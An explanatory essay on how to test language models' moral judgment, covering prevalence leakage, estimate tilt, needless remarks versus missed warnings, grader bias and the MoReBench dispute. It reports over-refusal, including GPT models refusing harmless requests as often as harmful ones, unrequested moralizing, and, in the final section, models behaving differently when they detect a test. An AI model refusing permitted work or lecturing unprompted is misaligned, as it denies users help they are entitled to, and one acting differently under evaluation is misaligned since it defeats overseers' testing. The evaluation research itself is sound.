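Most published moral scenarios are in models' training data, often along with commentary, so a test needs new ones. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 scenarios from earlier research and found that models' ratings then resembled people's significantly less. The answer format also matters. UAB Reporter quotes Haas and colleagues' paper about models that gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short answer.

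A leakage score should therefore be an average over many wordings. Suppose a model's ratings of the same act vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the test uses 50 wordings at each percentage, the standard error of the leakage is

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

The margin of error is about twice that, or 0.4. A leakage of 0.9 would then be clearly real, but 0.3 could be chance. Using the same 50 wordings at both percentages usually narrows the margin, because a wording that makes the act sound worse does so both times.

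Numerical ratings have another weakness. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an overview of recent research, the philosopher Seth Lazar writes that models' scores are hard to take seriously because models favor numbers that appear often in their training data. A model that answered "2" for anything mildly bad would seem to have no leakage, even if it had become more tolerant. Lazar's group instead has models choose between two statements. It repeats each comparison 20 times, reversing the order of the statements in half of the trials, and uses the share of wins as the score.

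The same method works for leakage. A tester could ask a model which is worse, padding an expense claim or taking a colleague's lunch, and vary only the percentage of staff who pad their claims. If the model picked padding 14 times out of 20 when 20% of staff did it, but only 8 times out of 20 when 80% did, its leakage would be 30 percentage points. A gap of that size could be chance with so few comparisons, so the tester would repeat the test with many other acts in place of taking the lunch.

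### Testing estimates of what people do

A model's moral judgments can also distort its factual estimates, for example by making it underestimate how many people do something it rates as wrong. To test for this, a developer can ask the model how common various acts are and compare its estimates with survey data. In one survey, for example, 38% of American drivers admitted to reading a text or email while driving.

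The survey questions should cover both admired acts, such as giving blood, and condemned ones. Suppose a model's estimates are on average 8 percentage points too low for condemned acts. It may be letting disapproval affect its estimates, or it may just guess low. If its estimates for admired acts are 6 points too high, guessing low can't be the explanation. The difference between the two average errors measures the moral tilt:

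tilt = average error for admired acts − average error for condemned acts = 6 − (−8) = 14 points

A model that guessed 10 points too high for everything would have a tilt of 0. It would be bad at estimating, but its errors would have nothing to do with morality. A test should therefore report the average size of the errors as well as the tilt.

The two groups of acts should also be about equally common. Anyone unsure of a percentage tends to guess a moderate figure, which is too high for rare acts and too low for common ones. If the condemned acts were mostly rare and the admired ones mostly common, this habit alone would produce a negative tilt and could hide a real tilt.

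Surveys are themselves biased toward behavior people approve of, because people underreport what they are ashamed of and exaggerate what they are proud of. If 45% of drivers read texts but only 38% admit it in a survey, a test based on that survey would mark a correct estimate as 7 points too high. Direct counts are better where they exist, like the researchers' count of how many pieces of petrified wood disappeared. The figures should also be newer than the model's training data, or the model may just be repeating a number from a press release.

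Models can also misjudge how people react to bad behavior. For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 scenarios in which someone breaks a norm, and had people predict how the offender and the onlookers would respond. Six models predicted punishment or other negative reactions in cases where people expected onlookers to do nothing. The gap widened when the onlooker was socially more distant from the offender. The people were also predicting, so the models could be right in some cases. But if the models are wrong, an assistant that tells a new employee "your colleagues will resent you for this" is making a false prediction, which the employee may mistake for moral guidance.

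### Two error rates for written replies

To see what an assistant would write to a user, developers need prompts that call for a written reply, because ratings and estimates don't show this. An unrequested moral remark should be warranted in some of the prompts and not in others. The most useful prompts come in pairs that differ by one detail. For example, one prompt might ask only how common affairs are, and the other might add that the user caught syphilis during an affair and hasn't told his wife.

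Two error rates then cover the two ways to fail:

- The rate of needless remarks is the share of replies with an unrequested moral remark, among prompts where none was warranted.
- The rate of missed warnings is the share of replies without a warning, among prompts where one was warranted.

The figures in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that 5% of the prompts warrant a warning.

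| Model | Needless remarks | Missed warnings | All errors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never comments | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Always comments | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Usually judges well | 8% | 10% | 8.1% |

If a company reported only needless remarks, the silent model would rank first, and if it reported only missed warnings, the model that lectures everyone would. Combining both kinds of mistake into one error rate doesn't help when warnings are seldom needed. The silent model would never tell the man to warn his wife, yet its error rate is 5%, compared with 8.1% for the model that usually judges well.

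Lazar describes a study in which researchers asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would harm nobody. The researchers also included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok helped with the harmless requests but also with many of the harmful ones. The GPT models could have passed for the best if tested only on the harmful requests, as could Grok if tested only on the harmless ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two kinds noticeably better.

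Graders need a strict definition of a warning. "It's important to consider the ethical implications" should not count as warning the man with syphilis, because it doesn't mention his wife or the infection. Graders should also record whether a reply treats what is common as acceptable, because neither rate measures that.

### Who grades the replies

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so developers often have another model grade them. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *MoReBench*. They had two human experts check replies against lists of specific criteria, then compared various models' decisions with one expert's. The best model, GPT-5, had an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of 77 out of 100 in its worst category. The two experts agreed well but not completely, with a kappa of 0.75. Whether a sentence moralizes is probably harder to judge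 than whether a reply mentions a particular consideration.

Grading errors matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of the replies that moralize but also flags 10% of those that don't. If a model really moralizes in 5% of its replies, the grader will report

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%

About two thirds of the flagged replies would be innocent. If people check a sample, the developer can estimate the grader's two rates and work backward to the true figure:

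true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 5%

This correction assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of error with every model, which may not be true, because graders can share the faults they are supposed to find. A grader that has learned to treat "lots of people do that" as harmless reassurance will pass it every time. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), language models checked, among other things, whether sentences were free of judgment on anyone's conduct. The models passed the researchers' test against human annotators but were more lenient than the annotators were.

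Human graders have biases too. *A moral Turing test* describes experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. Participants were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who actually had. Length and typos also affected their answers. Hiding the source helps only partly, because participants guessed it correctly more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. A developer can reduce the problem by mixing human replies with the models' and having several people grade each one. It should also publish how often the graders disagreed, because a difference of two percentage points between models means little if graders disagree about one reply in five.

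### The debate about moral competence

These tests measure particular habits. Researchers have spent much of 2026 arguing over how to measure whether models are good at moral reasoning in general. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. GPT-3.5's verdict on the sister who needed contraception was appropriate, but it is doubtful that it showed competence. A model that is right for the wrong reason may be wrong in the next case. Joshua May, the co-author UAB Reporter interviewed, doesn't believe that current models are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

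Galatolo and colleagues similarly object that most benchmarks grade only the final verdict. Their own benchmark also examines the reasoning before it, in which the model works out what a general value such as loyalty requires in the situation and then checks whether each option's consequences are consistent with that. They found that open models varied a lot and had persistent weaknesses.

MoReBench grades models' reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write its 23,018 criteria. A criterion might require the model to identify someone the decision affects, and each is weighted from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). Models' reasoning avoided harmful advice about 80% of the time but met fewer than half of the criteria for weighing considerations against each other. Larger models did not consistently score higher,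 and scores had almost no correlation with ability in mathematics or programming.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these results make models look worse than they are. A response that leaves out a consideration doesn't prove that the model can't identify it, so they asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the experts had. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the experts had included, while the same models' ordinary responses scored 68 to 72%.

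They also found fault with the experts' criteria. The instructions required each criterion to describe something most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 published criteria and flagged many as too specific. It rewrote those, and after a second model reviewed the rewrites, 44% of the criteria had changed. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

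The objection to the original scores is convincing, but the higher scores don't establish that models reason well. Models both rewrote the criteria and graded the responses, so a shared blind spot would go unnoticed. The revised test also barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, though they were already close before the rewriting, at 69.7 and 73.0. In the list-writing task, the old and small Mistral 7B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It seems more likely that listing considerations is much easier than weighing them than that small models reason about morality nearly as well as large ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

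Lazar also complains that a score of 60 or 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. The MoReBench paper does contain a small comparison. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and those meant to be high-quality scored only 53% on average. A second set, which argued for the opposite conclusions, scored 55%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the models', because longer responses have more chances to meet the criteria, but they do suggest that 60 or 70% isn't a poor score. The similar averages also suggest that a test can reward good reasoning without requiring a particular verdict.

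A model could do well on MoReBench and still have high leakage. It might list the employer's loss, the dishonesty and the unfairness to honest colleagues, then rate padding a point higher because 80% of the staff do it. Lazar reports that in newer work on 1,000 cases, models picked out the morally relevant facts about as well when the researchers added irrelevant material. That is compatible with the finding that emotional cues shift some models' ratings, since a model can notice the relevant facts and still give weight to irrelevant ones.

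### Tests and real conversations

Nearly all of these tests give models a short, tidy case. Snoswell and colleagues argue that whoever reduces a situation to its morally relevant features has done 99% of the work. They found that only one of 69 studies made a model pick out those features from raw information, and only three tested whether a model could recognize when it needed to know more before judging. Recognizing this matters a great deal when someone asks "Is it normal?" and gives no details.

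The leakage test has the same weakness, because it names the act, states the percentage and asks for a moral rating. In a real conversation, a user might spend ten minutes on a spreadsheet and then write, "Just round my miles up to 400, everyone here does." The model then has to detect the false claim in the request while working on a formula, without being asked for a rating. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and Lazar expects to face this problem in planned experiments on extreme cases.

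A developer can narrow the gap by hiding the relevant detail in a longer conversation and testing a harmless version of the same conversation for comparison. In the harmless version, the user might want the miles rounded because the firm's form accepts only multiples of ten. With users' permission, the developer can also have people grade a sample of real conversations for needless remarks and missed warnings. Real conversations that warrant a warning are rare, so a random sample of a thousand may contain only a handful, and the developer will have to search for more. A search that uses a model that overlooks the same details as the assistant will miss the conversations where the assistant failed to give a needed warning.
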